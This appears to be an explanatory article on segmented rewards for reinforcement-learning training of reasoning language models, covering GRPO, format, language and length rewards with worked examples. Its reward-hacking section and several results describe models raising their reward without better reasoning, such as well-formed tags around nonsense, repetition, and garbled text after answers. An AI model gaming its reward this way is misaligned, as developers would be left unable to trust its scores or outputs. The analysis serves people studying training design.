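# Segmented rewards for structured long chain-of-thought reasoning in language models

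## How rewards train a model to reason, and three ways to divide them

Segmented rewards are a method for training language models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each of the model's responses, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. A segmented reward splits that score into parts. Usually one part depends on whether the final answer is right, and others may depend on the response's layout, its length, or individual steps of the reasoning.

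A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Many then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate written examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model writes, so it can work without such examples. For mathematics or code, a short program can compute the score by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code against tests.

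A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "long chain of thought" for reasoning that has more tokens than usual and also shows more sophisticated behaviour. This behaviour includes branching and backtracking, where the model tries several paths and returns to an earlier point when one fails, and error correction, where it finds and repairs inconsistencies in its own steps. A long response that only repeats one paragraph would not qualify.

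### From a score to an update

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, most of which share one training loop. The model receives a question with a known answer and samples several responses, also called rollouts. A program scores each response. The optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less probable. The loop repeats with new questions and new samples, often for thousands of steps, without ever showing the model a correct derivation.

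The policy gradient expresses this adjustment in one formula. Let $x$ be the question, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of a sampled response, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to token $y_t$ after everything before it. The expected reward $J$ then rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

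The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change of weights that makes a token more probable. $A_t$ sets how strongly to apply that change, and a negative value reverses it. In REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method (1992), $A_t$ is the reward for the whole response.

Training on raw rewards makes updates noisy. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, wrong responses produce no update, and progress depends on which correct responses happen to be sampled. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the model's average reward, which reduces the variance of the update. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this doesn't change the expected update. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so the gradient of that sum is zero, even when multiplied by a constant. The reward minus the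 baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response or token did than expected.

The two algorithms behind most reasoning models differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate at every token how much reward is still to come, so different tokens of one response can have different advantages. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has risen far enough above its value at sampling time when the advantage is positive, or fallen far enough below it when the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing to the gradient.

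*DeepSeekMath* (2024) raises two objections to the critic. It is typically about as large as the model under training, which costs memory and computation, and because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, accurate estimates for the earlier tokens are hard to learn. The paper's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), keeps PPO's restraint on updates but drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and sets

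$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

as the advantage of every token in response $i$. This operation is group normalisation. Its effect depends on how rare success is. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, that response gets an advantage of about +3.87 and each of the others about −0.26. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every numerator is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. For this reason *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), like several other recipes, keeps only those groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect response.

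The original GRPO objective affects response length even when no reward depends on length. It averages over the tokens within each response before it averages over the group, so a token in a response of 1,000 tokens carries a tenth of the weight of a token in a response of 100. Each token in a long wrong response is therefore penalized less than each token in a short wrong one. Zhang and colleagues report that a variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length to correct the resulting bias towards short correct responses and long incorrect ones.

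Many recipes subtract a KL penalty, which is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's token probabilities and those of a reference model, usually a copy saved before reinforcement learning began. This discourages the model from drifting away from the reference, and the penalty is greatest for text to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. PPO-based training usually includes the penalty in the reward at each token, whereas GRPO keeps it as a separate term, so that the advantages depend only on the rewards. It is less clear whether reasoning models need the penalty. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by the Skywork-OR1 project on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which the penalty kept the model close to its reference and scores on a mathematics competition levelled off. Two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and still reported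 large gains, which suggests that it need not prevent progress but is weak evidence that it helps.

### Four responses to one problem

A small example shows the limits of a single reward. Suppose a model must compute 12 × 15 + 7, which is 187, and samples four responses. Two multiply correctly, get 180 and answer 187. The other two get 170 for 12 × 15 and answer 177. In each pair, one response puts its reasoning in tags that separate it from the answer, while the other runs the reasoning and answer together. The checking program can find the final answer in either layout. It gives an accuracy reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

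| Response | Accuracy reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and tagged | 1 | +1 |
| Correct and untagged | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong and tagged | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong and untagged | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of exactly +1 and −1. (This follows Wang and colleagues, who divide by $G$ when they compute the standard deviation. Software that divides by $G-1$ gives about ±0.87, and nothing else changes.)

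The accuracy reward doesn't depend on layout, so both correct responses get the same advantage, although the tags may matter a great deal to a reader or to a program that has to hide the reasoning from the user. If the opening tag is the first token of a tagged response, training on this group raises its probability once and lowers it once in the same context. Apart from any scaling by length, the two changes are equal and cancel. In a group where the correct responses happened to be the tagged ones, the tag would become more likely.

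The reward also does not identify which step made a response right or wrong. In the wrong responses, the multiplication is incorrect but the addition that follows it, 170 + 7 = 177, is correct, yet every token gets −1. A correct response with two useless detours would get +1 on every token, including those in the detours. Deciding which tokens or segments caused a reward is the problem of credit assignment, which GRPO with one reward per response does not address. The penalty on correct steps in wrong responses is offset only on average, over many samples, to the extent that those steps also occur in correct responses.

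An outcome reward depends only on the final result and is zero at every token except the last. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, regard this sparsity as the root of the credit assignment problem. *RREDCoT* (2026) describes the same difficulty in terms of reasoning steps, where another stretch of thought receives no immediate reward and affects the final reward only by changing the probabilities of the possible answers.

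A process reward is given for an intermediate step, at the token where that step ends. In the example, a process reward could be 0 for the false multiplication and 1 for the addition. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO in which a trained model, called a process reward model, scores each step. The algorithm normalises these scores over all steps in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Tokens in the same response can therefore have different advantages, even without a critic.

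### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the two-part reward

The tags in the example follow a practice that spread from one model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its researchers had made by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the prompt asked for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. Fixed rules computed an accuracy reward for the answer and a format reward for the use of the tags, and the total was their sum, with equal weights:

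$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

The reward formula has two terms, and neither places any condition on what the reasoning contains. The researchers wanted to watch the reasoning develop without steering it. The paper's introduction describes the signal as based solely on correct final answers, which is slightly imprecise because it leaves out the second term.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer. Zhang and colleagues list 71.0% for the same model, probably from an earlier version of the paper. Their table also lists 93.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which surpassed the score within months. They tabulate the reward designs of 15 reproductions of the recipe, with models of 1.5 to 32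 billion parameters. Eight combine accuracy and format rewards, five use accuracy alone, and two combine accuracy with length.

This record shows that the two-part reward is compatible with large gains in mathematics, but a single successful run cannot show whether the format reward contributed to them. *Reasoning Curriculum* deliberately omits the format reward on the grounds that it can hinder exploration.

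### What "segmented" can mean

A reward can have segments in three senses, and they place the cut in different things.

One way to divide the reward is by the regions of a response. R1-Zero's reward is a simple example, with one term for the answer and one for the tags around the reasoning. *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking* (2025) divides the output into tagged "reason" and "control" segments, where a control segment contains the model's decisions about how its thinking should proceed. Each segment has its own reward and its own advantage. The reward for a control segment combines a format check with a similarity score from another language model, GPT-4o, which compares the segment with a reference version.

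Rewards can also be divided by reasoning step, regardless of region. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each step. A step gets a positive reward only if it raises the log of that probability above the highest value reached after any earlier step, so a step that only restates earlier work gets nothing. The method then uses these scores to divide a length penalty among the steps, with less important steps penalized more.

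In the third sense, the reward function is divided by ranges of a measured quantity, usually length, and the text itself is not divided. Yeo and colleagues use one reward curve for correct responses, another for wrong responses, and a fixed penalty for any response that reaches the maximum length. A length of 3,000 tokens can therefore raise or lower the reward, depending on which piece of the function applies. Mathematicians would call this function piecewise. Calling it segmented invites confusion with the other two senses, because no segment of the response gets its own credit.

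A single reward can be segmented in more than one sense. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), which concerns reasoning about video, adds four terms together to form its reward. The format reward is 0 for a broken layout, 0.5 for the basic tags, and 1 only if the thinking part also goes through all the required steps in order. The length reward does not penalise responses within a target budget, and falls linearly beyond it. It falls gradually because of group normalisation. If every over-long response scored zero, many responses early in training would have identical scores, leaving little to compare within the group.

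In any of the three divisions, rewards that are computed separately may be combined before they reach the tokens. R1-Zero computes two rewards separately, but GRPO normalises only their sum, so a token in the middle of a derivation gets some of the credit for a closing tag. The reason-and-control method keeps its segments separate during normalisation too. Two methods that both reward structure can therefore distribute credit quite differently.

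### Reward hacking

Every reward stands in for something its designers want but cannot measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at what it was meant to measure. This requires no intent, despite the name, because the update strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why.

Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic measured the gap. Researchers split a collection of human preference judgements in half and trained a separate scoring model on each half. They then trained language models against one scorer and checked the results with the other. The two sets of scores agreed early in training, but at high rewards the scorer used in training gave higher scores than the independent one.

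DeepSeek's researchers cite this kind of failure as their reason for using fixed rules instead of learned scorers on reasoning tasks. No rule can check helpfulness, so they trained a scorer for it for the later model DeepSeek-R1. They applied preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the model's final reinforcement learning stage, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

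Fixed rules make a reward harder to exploit but don't prevent it, and each part added to the reward can rise without the reasoning improving. For example, a response with perfect tags and nonsense between them earns the full format reward. Yeo and colleagues observed a similar problem with a reward that depended partly on length. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on long chains of thought, then trained them on mathematics problems, using a rule to check the answers. After enough training, the reasoning on hard questions grew longer through repetition, while the word "alternatively", which the researchers used as a rough sign of branching, became less frequent.

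## Rewards for the layout of a response

Developers use format rewards, like the one for R1-Zero's tags, so that software can locate the parts of a response. During training, a program has to find the final answer in many thousands of responses, and software that hides the reasoning from users has to detect where it ends. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that clearly marked reasoning is easier to interpret and analyse.

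### From the template to the score

The prompt specifies the layout that the reward checks for. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers placed every question in the same short template, which describes an assistant that first thinks and then answers, names the think and answer tags, and shows the layout once with placeholder text. The question follows, then the word "Assistant" and a colon, and the model continues from there. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, so the template has to make a tagged response a likely continuation.

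In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted this text to train Qwen2.5 base models (pretrained models without fine-tuning) with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and reasoning problems. Their version repeats the instruction about the answer tags and adds that a program will extract the answer from `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a box around a formula. It ends with the opening think tag, so the model cannot leave that tag out.

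When the model stops or reaches the maximum length, a program compares the response with a pattern. A strict pattern for this template requires text inside think tags, then text inside answer tags, with nothing after them. A looser pattern might require only that each tag occurs somewhere. The difference matters because the model can put anything in the places the pattern leaves open, including more reasoning inside the answer tags, and still get the full format reward.

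Hu and colleagues use a separate routine to extract the text between the answer tags. A software library, Math-Verify, then parses this text and the reference answer as mathematical expressions and compares them to set the accuracy reward.

In the earlier problem whose answer is 187, a correct response with tags gets one point for layout and one for accuracy under R1-Zero's rule, because it matches the pattern and the extracted answer is 187. The score of a correct response without tags depends on the extraction routine. If the routine searches the whole response, it finds 187 and the response still gets its accuracy reward. If it looks only between answer tags, it finds nothing and the response scores 0. In that case, the accuracy reward depends on the layout even without a separate format reward.

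### What a violation costs

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a harsher rule in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which gives a reward of −1 to any response without its final answer inside `\boxed{}`. The table applies this rule and three others to the four responses from the multiplication example. "Tagged" means in the layout the rule requires, and the number in brackets is the advantage after group normalisation.

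| Rule | Correct, tagged | Correct, untagged | Wrong, tagged | Wrong, untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, answer found anywhere | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Accuracy plus 1 for layout | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 (−1.41) |
| Accuracy only, answer read inside tags | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| −1 for any violation | 1 (+1.51) | −1 (−0.90) | 0 (+0.30) | −1 (−0.90) |

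With equal weights for accuracy and layout, a correct answer without tags and a wrong answer with tags get the same reward, and neither contributes to the update in this group. The penalty ranks the wrong, tagged response higher, so training makes it more likely and the correct, untagged one less likely. When the routine reads answers only inside the tags, a correct response without them also loses its reward, but a wrong response gains nothing from having them.

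The rules also differ in how they treat questions that the model always gets wrong. Under an accuracy reward alone, these questions have no effect on training. If the rule also rewards layout or penalises violations, the tagged responses to such a question still get positive advantages, and the model learns only layout from that question.

All four rules are all-or-nothing about the layout, which becomes a problem as templates grow. Some templates have more parts, such as a plan before the derivation or the required sequence of steps in the video-reasoning reward described earlier. Suppose a template asks for a plan, a derivation and an answer, each with an opening and a closing tag. A model that gets each tag right 90% of the time, independently of the others, matches the whole template in 53% of its responses. At 50% per tag, it matches in only 1.6%, and more than three out of four groups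 of 16 responses contain no match. Every response in such a group gets the same format reward, so the model learns nothing about the layout from that group.

Partial credit avoids this by scoring each tag separately. A response with four of the six tags then scores higher than a response with two, so the model can learn the layout one tag at a time. The drawback is that the tag rewards can add up to a large share of the total reward.

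### When partial credit rivals a correct answer

Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5 instruct models, which are already fine-tuned to follow instructions, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The models had 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The required layout has one pair of tags for the working and another for the solution, and the reward is the sum of four scores.

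| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.0 if correct; 1.5 if within 10% of the right number; 0 if wrong; −0.5 if there is no readable answer |
| All tags | 1.5 if all four are present and well formed; otherwise 0.2 for each opening tag and 0.3 for each closing tag; −0.5 if any tag occurs twice |
| Solution tags | 1.0 for the pair; 0.3 for the opening tag alone |
| Calculation steps | from 0 for empty reasoning, or 0.1 for reasoning without step markers, to 1.0 for more than four steps |

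A response can therefore earn up to 3.5 points for structure, against 4.0 for a correct answer. The solution tags count twice, so some small mistakes lose many points. A response missing only the last closing tag gets 0.7 instead of 1.5 in the second row and 0.3 instead of 1.0 in the third, for a total loss of 1.5 points, as much as a nearly correct answer earns.

Chawla and colleagues describe correctness as the dominant signal, and it is the largest of the four terms. In their two examples, a correct response scores 7.5 with full structure and 4.1 with no tags or step markers. Under the same rules, a wrong answer with full structure scores 3.5, or 5.0 if it is within 10% of the right number, which is higher than the score for the correct response without structure.

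Group normalisation turns this ordering into a training signal. If the four responses form one group, the mean reward is 5.025, and the advantages are +1.62 for the correct, structured response, −0.02 for the near miss, −0.61 for the bare correct answer and −1.00 for the wrong, structured one. The update makes the bare correct answer less likely because it lacks the required layout. This may be what a designer wants if the model can easily produce the layout, since it can then score 7.5. It is more damaging when the model solves a problem only occasionally and does so without the tags.

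Structure appears to have accounted for much of the reward's growth during training. In the logs of one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the mean reward rose from 3.77 at step 30 to 7.21 at step 180, while accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 64.8% to 68.6%. If accuracy on the training problems rose by the same amount, full marks for the additional correct answers would explain only about 0.15 of the 3.44-point increase. The mean rewards are noisy because each step used only a few questions, with four responses to each. Chawla and colleagues compared ways of weighting tokens and used the same reward in every run, so their experiment cannot show what accuracy would have been without the points for structure.

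The 3-billion-parameter model had less to learn about the layout. It averaged 6.8 of the possible 7.5 points at step 5, and after 180 steps its accuracy was 84.6%, the same as its measured score before training. (The paper uses a lower baseline, 83.1%, after subtracting 1.5 points to allow for sensitivity to the prompt's format.)

### Rewarding one language throughout

Layout rewards can also apply to the whole chain of thought. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain, which made its reasoning hard to read. For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers therefore added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

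$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}.$$

A chain of 400 words with 380 in the target language gets a score of 0.95. The score changes gradually, so the model gets some credit for removing a few foreign words even if others remain. DeepSeek's researchers added the score directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning tasks and general requests.

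The researchers tested the language consistency reward on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without the reward, the reasoning became less consistent in language during training. With it, consistency stayed stable. Performance was comparable on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. The researchers accepted this loss because people prefer reasoning in one language and find it easier to read. The paper tests only this 7-billion-parameter model and shows the results as curves, so the size of the loss in the full DeepSeek-R1 is unknown.

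A language-consistency reward can also lower accuracy in a different way when users write in many languages. *Think Natively* (2025), a study of multilingual reasoning, trained a model called M-Thinker-1.5B with this reward among others. It found that removing the reward raised accuracy, but that the model then answered every question in English. The model probably reasons better in English, so a reward for accuracy alone favours switching to it. Here the consistency reward prevents the model from using its strongest language, whereas in DeepSeek's experiment it mainly prevented the model from mixing languages.

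### Strict rewards, loose rewards and none

Results on tag and box rewards seem to conflict. Zeng and colleagues used GRPO to train base models on GSM8K problems and competition problems from MATH. They compared their standard reward, which depended on accuracy alone, with the version that penalises a missing box. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses grew rapidly longer early in training without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy later fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

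The comparison consists of training curves for these two models. With the standard reward, Llama-3.1-8B's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 40.3% to 55.2%. Zeng and colleagues argue that many base models cannot follow the format at first, so the penalty falls on correct attempts and discourages exploration. This explanation fits the Llama result and the last row of the table of rules above. It fits Qwen's late decline less well, because that model already followed the format.

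Hu and colleagues used no separate format reward, but layout still affected the reward because they extracted answers only from inside the answer tags. A correct response without the tags received no reward. The base models produced well-formed responses with high probability from the beginning, and the proportion rose quickly during training. Hu and colleagues conclude that a simple reward is enough and that complicated ones leave room for reward hacking. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base. Hu and colleagues used PPO and DeepSeek used GRPO, so comparing the scores reveals little about the effect of format rewards.

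A loose template caused a different problem in a much larger model. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained base models of 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters on mathematics with a two-part reward like R1-Zero's. To save computation, it compared templates only on the smaller model. The loose template required a thinking part between tags, followed by free text. The strict template also required the answer to be in tags, with nothing after the last closing tag.

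Under the loose template, responses rapidly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. Tang and colleagues read the responses and found that the model had begun to add endless garbled text after the answer and never stopped properly. The strict template fixed this, and they used it in all later training. It both added answer tags and required a proper stop, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of the two changes. The stopping rule is the more plausible cause of the improvement, because the garbled text came after the answer.

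GRPO doesn't separate text that earns nothing from the rest of a response, so when a correct response continues with nonsense, training reinforces both and the nonsense can spread. In their first training stage, Tang and colleagues also summed the updates over all tokens without dividing by length, to encourage longer reasoning, so a long tail of nonsense added to the total update from a correct response. Under the strict rule, according to Tang and colleagues, only responses that end properly receive any credit. This is stricter than their reward formula suggests, since simply adding the rewards would still leave an unfinished response with its accuracy reward.

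### Format rewards and risky actions

A layout error can be more serious when a model uses tools, because a malformed request may not run. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text, to answer questions about long videos. In each turn, the model writes a thought and then an action, each in its own tags. The action can request frames from part of the video, convert a time into a frame number, or give the answer. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 2,392 examples of these actions and then applied GRPO.

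When He and colleagues included a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model's use of actions fell rapidly early in training. They attribute this drop to risk, because a model that answers immediately, even with a guess, reliably gets the format reward, while one that tries an action may make a format error and get nothing.

A little arithmetic shows how a format reward can reverse the better choice. Let $g$ be the accuracy of an immediate guess, $a$ the accuracy of a well-formed response that uses actions, and $e$ the proportion of such attempts that contain a format error and score zero. If a correct answer earns 1 and a correct format earns $f$, the average gain from using actions instead of guessing is

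$$(1-e)(a+f)-(g+f)=(1-e)a-g-ef.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that guesses are always well-formed and are right 30% of the time. Attempts that use actions contain an error 30% of the time and then earn nothing, but the well-formed ones are right 50% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1, using actions averages 0.35 and guessing averages 0.30. Adding a format reward of 1 raises the averages to 1.05 and 1.30, so guessing becomes the better choice. This happens because an error now also loses the format reward, and only attempts that use actions risk an error.

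He and colleagues therefore dropped the format reward. Invalid actions were already penalized, because the software that executed them ended the response and the model lost any chance of the accuracy reward. After training this way on the Video-Holmes benchmark's training set, the model scored 56.1% on the benchmark's test questions, up from 27.8% for the original model. That gain reflects the whole method, and the direct evidence against the format reward is the decline in actions.

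*DeepDive* (2025) found the opposite in another task with several turns. It trained a web-search agent to answer difficult questions, with and without a strict format reward, and tested it every 40 steps on 266 questions from the BrowseComp benchmark. Accuracy stayed near 8% without the reward, but rose steadily with it and remained about 2 percentage points higher throughout training. That is about five questions, so the difference at any one checkpoint could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain a difference that persisted throughout training.

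Mathematics provides another exception. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) tested a variant of GRPO called polyGRPO on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in several languages. Removing polyGRPO's format reward lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average from 75.9% to 71.7%, below the 73.0% it reached with ordinary GRPO, and lowered the 3-billion-parameter version's average from 64.7% to 61.6%. Both are instruct models, unlike the base models that did badly in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

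### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises from differences in how often the starting model already follows the template and how much reward it loses when it does not.

If every response in a group follows the template, a format reward adds the same amount to each, and group normalisation subtracts it again, leaving the advantages unchanged. This was nearly the case for Hu and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models, which used the tags with little encouragement. But if a model rarely follows the template and the penalty for a violation is −1, nearly all its responses get −1 whether they are right or wrong, and the few that score higher do so mainly because of their layout. Llama-3.1-8B had this difficulty in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

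An average compliance rate can hide differences between kinds of response. The video model from He and colleagues almost always used the right format when it answered immediately, but it was less reliable when it tried to use actions. The format reward therefore favoured immediate answers, which were not what the designers wanted. The loose template in Tang and colleagues' experiment had the reverse fault. It was easy to satisfy, but it had no rule about stopping, so the model lost no reward for failing to stop.

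*DeepDive*'s result is harder to explain this way, since its agent also had to produce well-formed actions over several turns. Its model may have made fewer errors at the start, or its reward may have left less to gain from a quick guess. Both explanations are speculative without compliance rates for the two systems. The late decline of Qwen-2.5-7B is also unexplained, but it suggests that a strict penalty can do harm even when a model initially follows the format.

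Developers can also raise compliance before they start rewarding it. One option is to use simpler prompts, as Zeng and colleagues did for Llama-3.1-8B and other weak instruction-followers because complex prompts often made training unstable. Another is supervised fine-tuning on examples in the desired layout, but this can limit later progress. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short solutions to mathematics problems, for either 100 or 500 steps, and then applied GRPO. Both versions began with much higher accuracy than the base model but reached a lower maximum, especially after 500 steps of fine-tuning. They also less often checked their work or listed alternatives. Part of the loss may come from imitating short solutions, so examples with long chains of thought might not have the same effect.

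## Rewards for the length of a response

A length reward depends on the number of tokens in a response. Developers use length rewards to make a model reason for longer on hard problems, to save computation, or to keep responses from reaching the maximum length. The rewards in this section use only the length of the whole response and, in some cases, whether its answer is correct. They therefore treat a useful check and a repeated paragraph of the same length alike, unlike the penalties that some methods apply to individual steps.

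Responses can grow too long even when the reward doesn't depend on length. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long chains of thought from a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained them with PPO on the MATH problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew until many of them hit the limit of 14,336 generated tokens. A response cut off at the limit usually has no final answer, so accuracy on the training problems fell, at some points almost to zero. The share of truncated responses levelled off before it reached 100%. Yeo and colleagues think the limit had begun to act as a penalty, since a truncated response gets a lower reward than a finished correct one.

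### Four shapes of length reward

Let $L$ be the number of tokens in a response, $L_{\max}$ the maximum, and $R_{\text{accuracy}}$ the accuracy reward.

The mildest of the four shapes affects only responses that come close to the limit. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, adds a penalty that begins in a buffer of $B$ tokens below the maximum:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le L_{\max}-B\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-B)-L}{B} & L_{\max}-B<L\le L_{\max}\\[2pt] -1 & L>L_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

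With a maximum of 20,480 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, a response of 16,384 tokens loses nothing, one of 18,432 loses half a point and one of 20,480 loses a full point. Without the buffer, a sound derivation could count as a failure for running one token over the limit. Because the penalty grows gradually, training can favour responses that end a little earlier, before they are truncated.

L1, also from 2025, trains a model to follow a length that the prompt requests. Its basic reward subtracts a penalty for missing the target in either direction:

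$$R=R_{\text{accuracy}}-\alpha\,|L_{\text{target}}-L|.$$

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty of this form to train a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a worldwide network of contributors' computers. The constant $\alpha$ is the reward lost for each token by which a response misses its target length. If a correct answer earns 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.0003, a miss of about 3,333 tokens cancels the accuracy reward. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct response of 8,000 tokens scores −0.2, less than a wrong response of exactly 4,000 tokens, which scores 0. Such a reward suits a user who needs a predictable length, but a hard problem may need more tokens than the target allows.

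LASER (2025) replaces the slope with a step. A correct response earns a fixed bonus $b$ if it stays within a target length, and a wrong response earns no bonus at any length:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{accuracy}}+b & \text{if the answer is correct and } L\le L_{\text{target}}\\ R_{\text{accuracy}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under a step reward with a target of 4,000 tokens, correct responses of 500 and 3,900 tokens score the same, so the reward does not encourage shortening a response that already fits. If every correct response to a question is far above the target, none earns the bonus, and the reward cannot favour the shortest.

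The fourth shape, the cosine reward of Yeo and colleagues, pushes correct and wrong responses in opposite directions. A short correct response scores higher than a long correct one, which saves computation. A short wrong response scores lower than a long wrong one, which is meant to keep the model working on questions it has not solved. Each curve has the form

$$R(L)=r_L+\frac{1}{2}(r_0-r_L)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right),$$

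where $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ the value it approaches at the limit. (The formula printed in the paper, with its arguments in the order given, swaps these two values. The version here follows the paper's definitions of them.)

### The cosine reward in numbers

In most of Yeo and colleagues' experiments, the reward for a correct answer fell from 2 to 1 as the response got longer, and the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. Any response that reached the length limit got −10. The table gives the rewards at three lengths, and its last column gives the probability of being right at which the expected reward for answering is zero.

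| Share of the maximum length | Tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 | 82% |
| One half | 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 | 77% |
| Three quarters | 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 | 56% |

Lengthening a response from a quarter to three quarters of the maximum lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.71 points but raises the reward for a wrong one by 7.07. The gap between the two columns, which is the benefit of being right, therefore shrinks from 10.4 points to 2.6.

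On the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine reward kept response length and training accuracy steadier than the plain accuracy reward did, and the model also scored higher on benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Yeo and colleagues combined the cosine reward with a repetition penalty, and the model's average over four benchmarks rose from 47.3% after fine-tuning to 49.7%. They report no scores for the plain accuracy reward from the same starting point because that run collapsed. Since the gain of 2.4 points is modest, the cosine reward may have helped mainly by keeping training from collapsing.

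The curve stretches with the maximum length, so the choice of limit matters too. Yeo and colleagues compared total context windows of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the Llama model, using the same number of training samples. The 8,000-token window did best. They suggest that a model needs more training to use a longer window.

### When it pays to stop and answer

The break-even chance follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the model would be right with probability $p$ if it answered now, and that the rewards at the current length are $r_c$ for a correct answer and $r_w$ for a wrong one. The expected reward for answering is $p\,r_c+(1-p)\,r_w$. It is positive when

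$$p>\frac{-r_w}{r_c-r_w}.$$

Halfway to the limit, the right-hand side is 5/6.5, or 77%, so a model that would be right 60% of the time has an expected reward of −1.1. At three quarters of the limit, the expected reward for the same accuracy is positive.

Yeo and colleagues used this idea to explain how length responded when they changed the reward's settings. They kept the rewards for wrong answers and raised those for correct ones, first to a curve that falls from 6 to 5 and then to one that falls from 10 to 9. Responses were longer when correct answers earned less relative to wrong ones. They describe this as a trained form of risk aversion, in which the ratio of the two rewards determines how confident the model must be before answering has a positive expected value. The break-even chances do fall in the right order:

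| Reward for a correct answer | At one quarter | At one half | At three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 falling to 1 | 82% | 77% | 56% |
| 6 falling to 5 | 59% | 48% | 22% |
| 10 falling to 9 | 46% | 34% | 14% |

This explanation compares the value of answering now with a reward of zero. That value has to be compared with the value of answering later, because a model cannot get zero by declining to answer and can only write more.

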